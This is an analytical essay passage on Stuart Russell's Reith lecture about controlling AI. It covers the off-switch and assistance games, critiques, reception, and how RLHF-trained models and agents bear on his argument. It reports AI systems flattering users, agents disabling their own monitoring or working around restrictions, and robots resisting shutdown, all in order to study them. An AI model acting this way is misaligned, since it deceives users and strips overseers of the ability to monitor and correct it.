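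The phone is a weak counterexample because it doesn't plan. The bee is a better one, but it is consistent with Russell's claim. He says only that a machine will avoid being switched off when staying on serves its objective. A bee's sting protects the colony even if the bee dies. Similarly, a robot that could achieve its objective by destroying itself would do so.

Russell accepts all the premises, given the standard model, but he does not predict that the conclusion will come true. He told Pinker that he did not think it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". People would probably get early warnings, he said, and would either restrict further development or find out how to make it safe. In the essay he writes that the standard model makes loss of control "almost inevitable". Both statements can be true only if people abandon the standard model or stop in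 time. So he and Pinker disagree less about the likely future than about whether describing disasters helps to prevent them. Pinker worried that such stories draw talented people away from problems like climate change.

### Three principles and the assistance game

Russell presented his remedy in the fourth lecture. The European Union had asked him whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics could become law, and he had replied that they were illogical and unworkable. He offered three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Prospect and Fitton (2022), in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, both quote these principles.

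In Russell's 2016 version, the machine served human "values". He later changed the word because it made people ask whose morality he meant to install. In a passage of *Human Compatible* reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says he only wants machines to "give me the right pizza" and not accidentally destroy the human race.

The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ). The state of the world is s, the human's and robot's actions are a<sub>H</sub> and a<sub>R</sub>, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises them as it observes the human.

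Suppose a robot initially assigns equal probability to someone preferring tea or coffee, and people reach for their favourite nine times out of ten. When the person reaches for coffee, the probability that they prefer it rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The person can also help by pointing or saying which they prefer, since both players gain when the robot learns.

These games are hard to solve when there are many possible preferences. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the first method that works at scale dates from 2025 and produced an assistant for the building game Minecraft that can handle more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. However, goals in Minecraft are much easier to describe than what people want from life.

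### The off switch

Russell's main evidence that uncertainty makes machines safer comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), another paper he co-wrote. The paper models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

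Suppose an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it defers to the person, and the person knows the action's true value, they will allow a good action and switch the robot off before a bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A robot working for that person's benefit should therefore not disable its off switch.

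Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person than by acting on its own. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so deferring has no advantage.

Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave the person a fixed chance of choosing wrongly. If that chance is e in the example, deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 3e, or 7 − 10e. At an error rate of 30 per cent it is worth 4, the same as acting. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

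| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted on its own. Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot compares the person's error rate with its own confidence, which may be misplaced. A robot that is wrongly 99 per cent sure will override anyone who errs more than one time in a hundred.

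Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them. The one-step model also leaves out other ways of learning. Its authors point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 extension by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's aims.

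According to one summary of the fourth lecture, Russell said that a machine must always allow itself to be switched off. The theorem does not guarantee this for people who make mistakes. In the University of Surrey's *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems*, Adrian Hilton, who directs an AI institute there, called for points at which a machine must check with a person, and for stronger controls than Russell's "three-pronged approach". A fixed checkpoint has the advantage of applying even when the robot is confident. But for a capable enough robot with a fixed objective, the checkpoint is another obstacle to get around, so Hilton's proposal may still need something like Russell's.

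### People without a complete set of preferences

The off-switch example assumes that the action has a definite value for the person. The theory of utility that Russell builds on makes a similar assumption, called completeness, which holds that a person given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some choices don't seem to fit this assumption. Someone torn between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer may be just as torn after being offered an extra £500 a year to practise law. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value to them, the £500 would have made them prefer law.

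*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that records of people's choices cannot reveal their values in such cases, because there is no preference to find. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, connect the problem to the off switch. Developers often train language models by requiring people to choose between two answers. A person who cannot compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look irrational to the machine, and in the off-switch game, apparent irrationality gives the machine less reason to defer to them. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable.

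In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) goes further and names assistance games among the methods at fault. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If that is right, the robot has no correct θ to learn, and assuming one exists is already a moral commitment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also questions whether preferences can adequately represent human values.

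Russell has answered a related criticism from Gardels, who wrote that humanity has no single set of values. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field thought it did. He said that a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, and that any decision affecting people who disagree will need trade-offs, whoever makes it. This is a good reply about disagreements between people, but it does not address the would-be musician, whose own preferences are incomplete.

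Russell acknowledges that people's preferences change. He asks whether a machine in 2022 should satisfy the preferences a person has that year or those the same person will have in 2035. He also warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He does not claim to have a solution.

Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would at least keep a machine from attributing to them a preference they don't have. Spizzirri objects that the machine must still pick one option when it acts, and that asking a person every time is impractical. But it could ask only about choices that are both important and hard, and leave the would-be musician to choose a career without its help.

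## Reception, and the lecture's claims tested from 2022 to 2026

Most of the first reviewers found Russell's account of the danger convincing. They had not yet heard his remedy, which he kept for the last lecture.

### Press and columnists

The New Statesman's critic described the lectures as "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". The critic noted that Russell quoted Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1609 that the mechanical arts "may be turned either way", and that Russell listed harms AI was already doing, including racial and gender bias, disinformation and cybercrime. The critic accepted Russell's account of social media without questioning it, adding, "We've all witnessed the results." People had seen many angry posts, but nobody had measured whether the algorithms made users more predictable.

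Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) focused more on the definition of intelligence. The same week, Radio 4 had broadcast a series about people looking for sperm donors online, in which one couple had begun to consider desperate measures. The reviewer suggested that if humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives, they may also be stupid "to the extent that we will do anything to achieve our objectives". McCarty thought the definition left out too much, whereas this reviewer's joke implies that it includes too much, since it counts the obsessive pursuit of a goal as intelligent. People's other wants usually restrain them, but one want can crowd out the rest for a while.

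The Herald's columnist reported Russell's hope that people will have thought through what it means for AI to far exceed human abilities by the time it does. The columnist wrote that this depends on who is doing the thinking, and noted that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had just given business leaders a talk about Peppa Pig.

The Day's *The most profound change in human history*, an explainer with a glossary for young readers, gives its own example, in which a very capable machine told to make money on the stock market buys shares in arms companies and then starts a world war. The article then presents the view that people must teach AI to think morally. Russell asks for less, since a machine that had learned that its owners don't want a world war could avoid this plan without any theory of ethics.

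Philip Ball wrote in Prospect that Russell was neither an "over-optimistic Pollyanna" nor a "doomsaying Cassandra". But Ball had doubts about the goal of building a machine with all human abilities. He suspected that a mind is not a set of modules that engineers can add or leave out, and that such a machine might also need feelings and perhaps consciousness. People would then owe it moral consideration, a burden he thought they could do without.

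Ball also cited an example from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. A machine told to sell more IVF treatment might learn to encourage people to put off having children, and its makers might never know. Rahwan recommends studying such machines by watching what they do, as scientists study animals. That would complement Russell's approach, because even a carefully designed machine needs checking.

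The most searching questions came from a column for the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of groups concerned with internet policy. The columnist accepted that preparing for general-purpose AI was prudent, but complained that people compare today's narrow tools with an imagined future and forget the years between. The columnist argued that what governments decide about ordinary software now will limit what they can do about more capable software later, and asked who would make these decisions. American, Chinese and European standards might differ, public services might adopt AI mainly to cut costs, and most countries in the global South would have little say. To the columnist, Russell's hope that governments would cooperate seemed optimistic.

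Russell concedes much of this in the essay. He says that AI needs a theory of how systems fit into society, something like city planning for buildings, and that leaving this to the market is unlikely to work, but he leaves the subject to the volume's other contributors. He is also more pessimistic about enforcement than the columnist supposed. He writes that some "Dr. Evil" might remove the safety features and deploy a badly designed system anyway, and that the world's record of fighting malware gives no grounds for optimism.

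### One expert and a microphone

Keith Scott of De Montfort University objected to the format in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* (2022), which discusses the second lecture, on AI in warfare. He timed the recording and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, about 74 per cent of the programme, while ten audience members shared a little over seven minutes.

Scott complained that the BBC had handed the subject to a campaigner against autonomous weapons, and that the questions at the end gave a false impression of a free exchange. He said listeners heard almost nothing about supply and planning, where he thought Western forces were more likely to use AI, and he suggested a panel or a debate instead. He did not say that Russell was wrong to fear autonomous weapons.

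The timings prove little, because a lecturer is supposed to do most of the talking. The choice of speaker matters more, including for the first lecture. Russell founded a research centre to solve the problem he was describing, and Pinker or LeCun would have told the audience something different. Robin Pomeroy, who interviewed Russell for a World Economic Forum podcast, joked that the lectures had made him feel like an expert, which he hadn't been a couple of weeks before. Scott was worried about roughly this effect.

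### "A long way", and the doubts about scale

Russell's remark that general-purpose AI was a long way off is hard to test because he gave no number of years. He was more specific in the essay, where he doubted that scale would be enough and named areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs, including language understanding, decision-making over long timescales, and the use of accumulated knowledge in learning.

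Progress came first in language, where Russell had acknowledged that machines might soon improve as much as they had at recognising images. He said this could bring capable personal assistants, good tutoring programs, and search engines that answered questions instead of listing links. ChatGPT appeared before the end of 2022, and companies were soon selling all three. Russell was right about what the progress would make possible but too doubtful about the method, since much of the improvement came from larger networks and more text. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a commentator in Crikey wrote that Russell saw in it "the first sparks" of artificial general intelligence.

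In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced a way to measure progress on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure the 50 per cent time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best models at the time, it was about an hour.

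The horizon has since grown faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR has also reported that the skills that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

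METR's results show large gains in one of the areas where Russell thought the field was stuck, but they don't show that a machine can do everything people can. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model still fails half the tasks that are as long as its horizon.

Much of the recent gain came from using reinforcement learning on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Russell could argue that this is the kind of breakthrough he said was needed. But reinforcement learning is an old idea, and the models are neural networks of the kind he already knew. The advance looks closer to the extra data and computing power he doubted would be enough than to a new concept.

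Progress has been fast but fairly regular, so it does not much resemble the story of Rutherford and Szilard, which Russell told to warn that a problem can go from impossible to solved overnight. But anyone relying on the old trend would have guessed too low. At the old rate of a factor of three a year, a one-hour horizon reaches about six hours after 20 months, compared with about 46 hours at a factor of ten.

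### The swing back to logic

Russell's clearest forecast in the essay was that AI would swing back from deep learning to logic and probability. He expected engineers to build systems from separate parts with clear meanings, instead of having one network learn a whole job from raw data. He argued that deep networks need far more examples than people do and often fail in unfamiliar situations. He thought these faults might contribute to the failure of flagship projects such as self-driving cars. Engineers can also inspect a modular system more easily and give it knowledge directly instead of supplying thousands of examples.

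So far the field has moved in the opposite direction. Language models reason in ordinary words and have learned much of the common sense that, as Ball wrote in Prospect, nobody knew how to express in formal rules.

The forecast still has more than five years to run, and part of it may yet come true. Language models now write programs and formal proofs, which conventional software then runs or checks. But the neural network does the reasoning in these systems. Russell had imagined something closer to the reverse, with deep learning mainly connecting a logical system to input from its cameras and microphones.

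### How developers train a language model

The lecture's main claim was that giving machines fixed objectives is a mistake, and language models are now its most important test. Developers train these models in stages. In the first stage, a network processes an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment). If it gave probability p to the word that came next, its penalty is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty.

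The resulting model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers is better, for many pairs of answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. In the usual formula, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>).

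Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. When a result can be checked, for example by running tests on a program, developers can use the check as the reward instead of the ratings.

This process can turn a slight bias in people's ratings into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose people prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt correct one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will then score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), which is about 0.41. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of that answer by e<sup>0.41/β</sup>, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, it will end up giving the flattering one 98 per cent of the time.

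### Whether this is still the standard model

On one view, nothing essential has changed, because people still choose a quantity for the machine to raise or lower at every stage of training. The reward model is trained on human judgments, but it normally stays fixed while the language model learns from it. Its scores don't account for anything the raters failed to notice or didn't care about. Flattery is the sort of fault Russell's argument predicts. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that because developers train chatbots to please, the chatbots may tell users what they want to hear even when it is false.

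The opposing view is that the objective belongs to the training and not to the finished model. A satnav searches for a route to a set destination, but a language model does not look up the reward formula when it answers a question. It has tendencies that the training strengthened, which may or may not amount to goals. Russell writes in the essay that the dangerous objectives "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted", but the developers of a language model may not know what objective, if any, it has.

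This is a real gap in his diagnosis, but it isn't reassuring. Engineers can read a badly written objective and correct it, but if a goal has developed inside a network during training, they have to find it before they can correct it.

Training on human ratings also has something in common with the assistance game, because the machine learns what people want from what they do. In his essay, Russell says the main difference between the old model and his new one is whether information about preferences flows from people to the machine "at 'run-time'", meaning while the machine is working. People who use chatbots supply such information whenever they give instructions or reject a draft.

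The training itself does less well on this test. Raters disagree, the reward model turns their disagreement into a single score, and the language model cannot get clarification from them. Russell accepts that a machine can average over its uncertainty when it has no chance of learning more. He says averaging is a mistake when more evidence is available, and more evidence about people's preferences is nearly always available.

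By Russell's test, developers train language models within the standard model, but people use them in a way that partly resembles an assistance game. That resemblance is not enough for the guarantees of assistance games to apply. A chatbot may ask a question because its training rewarded asking, and it may fail to ask when the stakes are high. The off-switch theorem covers a robot that works for a person's benefit and tracks its uncertainty about what the person wants, and no one has shown that a chatbot does either.

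### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Companies now also use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The same month Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

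A misspecified objective could explain both. If training rewards an agent for finishing its task and doesn't penalize it for ignoring restrictions, the agent will learn to work around a restriction as it would a broken link. Russell's coffee-fetching robot disables its off switch for much the same reason.

But an agent could also have misread what it was allowed to do, which would be closer to the basic mistakes that Pinker thought a clever machine would not make. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for its own cases. Researchers could investigate by repeating the tasks with the limits spelled out. An agent that had misunderstood should then stop, while one that had learned to finish no matter what would probably keep looking for a way around the limits.

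The OpenAI cases also bear on the most disputed step in Russell's control argument, the claim that a capable machine will protect its objective from people. An agent that escapes monitoring is harder to stop, but that doesn't mean the agents weakened the monitoring for that reason, and Russell's argument requires some evidence that they did.

### Russell's position since the lecture

Russell still recommends much the same remedy as in 2021, but he now talks as if there is far less time. In *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, a later talk subtitled "On Second Thoughts", he asked whether recent advances had put artificial general intelligence within reach. In the lecture, he had simply said it was "a long way" off. In the later talk, he also said that Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think doom inevitable. This is a little unfair to Turing, who in his BBC talk wasn't sure the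 danger would come at all.

Despite these second thoughts, Russell's solution was still a new kind of AI that is provably beneficial to humans. After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, he gave London Futurists an interview on the same theme, titled *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. The slogan fits his view that engineers should build safety into the design, because a capable machine could get around safeguards added afterwards.

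By June 2026 Russell was warning that humanity was already losing control of the technology, according to a German news report, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* ("AI expert Russell warns of the extinction of humanity", 2026). Six years earlier he had told Pinker that such an outcome was not particularly plausible, because he expected people to heed early warnings. The June warning suggests that he has lost some of that confidence.

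In the ERR interview, published in November 2026, Russell said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Users can strip out the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons. This is the essay's Dr. Evil problem, with far more people able to cause the harm. He also warned that agents might steal inside information, trade on it and help to cause an economic crash. He said that agents had so far been naive about hiding such thefts.

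He also warned that children can quickly lose the ability to think for themselves if they leave the hard parts to AI. In the essay, he describes the same danger for a whole civilisation, referring to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) and imagining people growing feebler as machines take over running everything.

Daily Baltic reported that Russell told ERR machines should still be uncertain about their goals. He also said that when they lack information, they should put humanity's interests above the individual user's. This again raises the APC column's question of who decides, because a machine would need some account of humanity's interests before it could overrule anyone to serve them.

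He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, which he admitted would be difficult to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. The code is for machines that would not let people switch them off, whereas his fourth lecture had relied on machines that would. It is closer to the outside controls Hilton wanted.

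He suggested that manufacturers build an unremovable lock into chips to deal with open-weight models, because no one can contain software once it is in circulation. The lock would not affect chips already in use, and Russell thinks the danger could arrive within a year.
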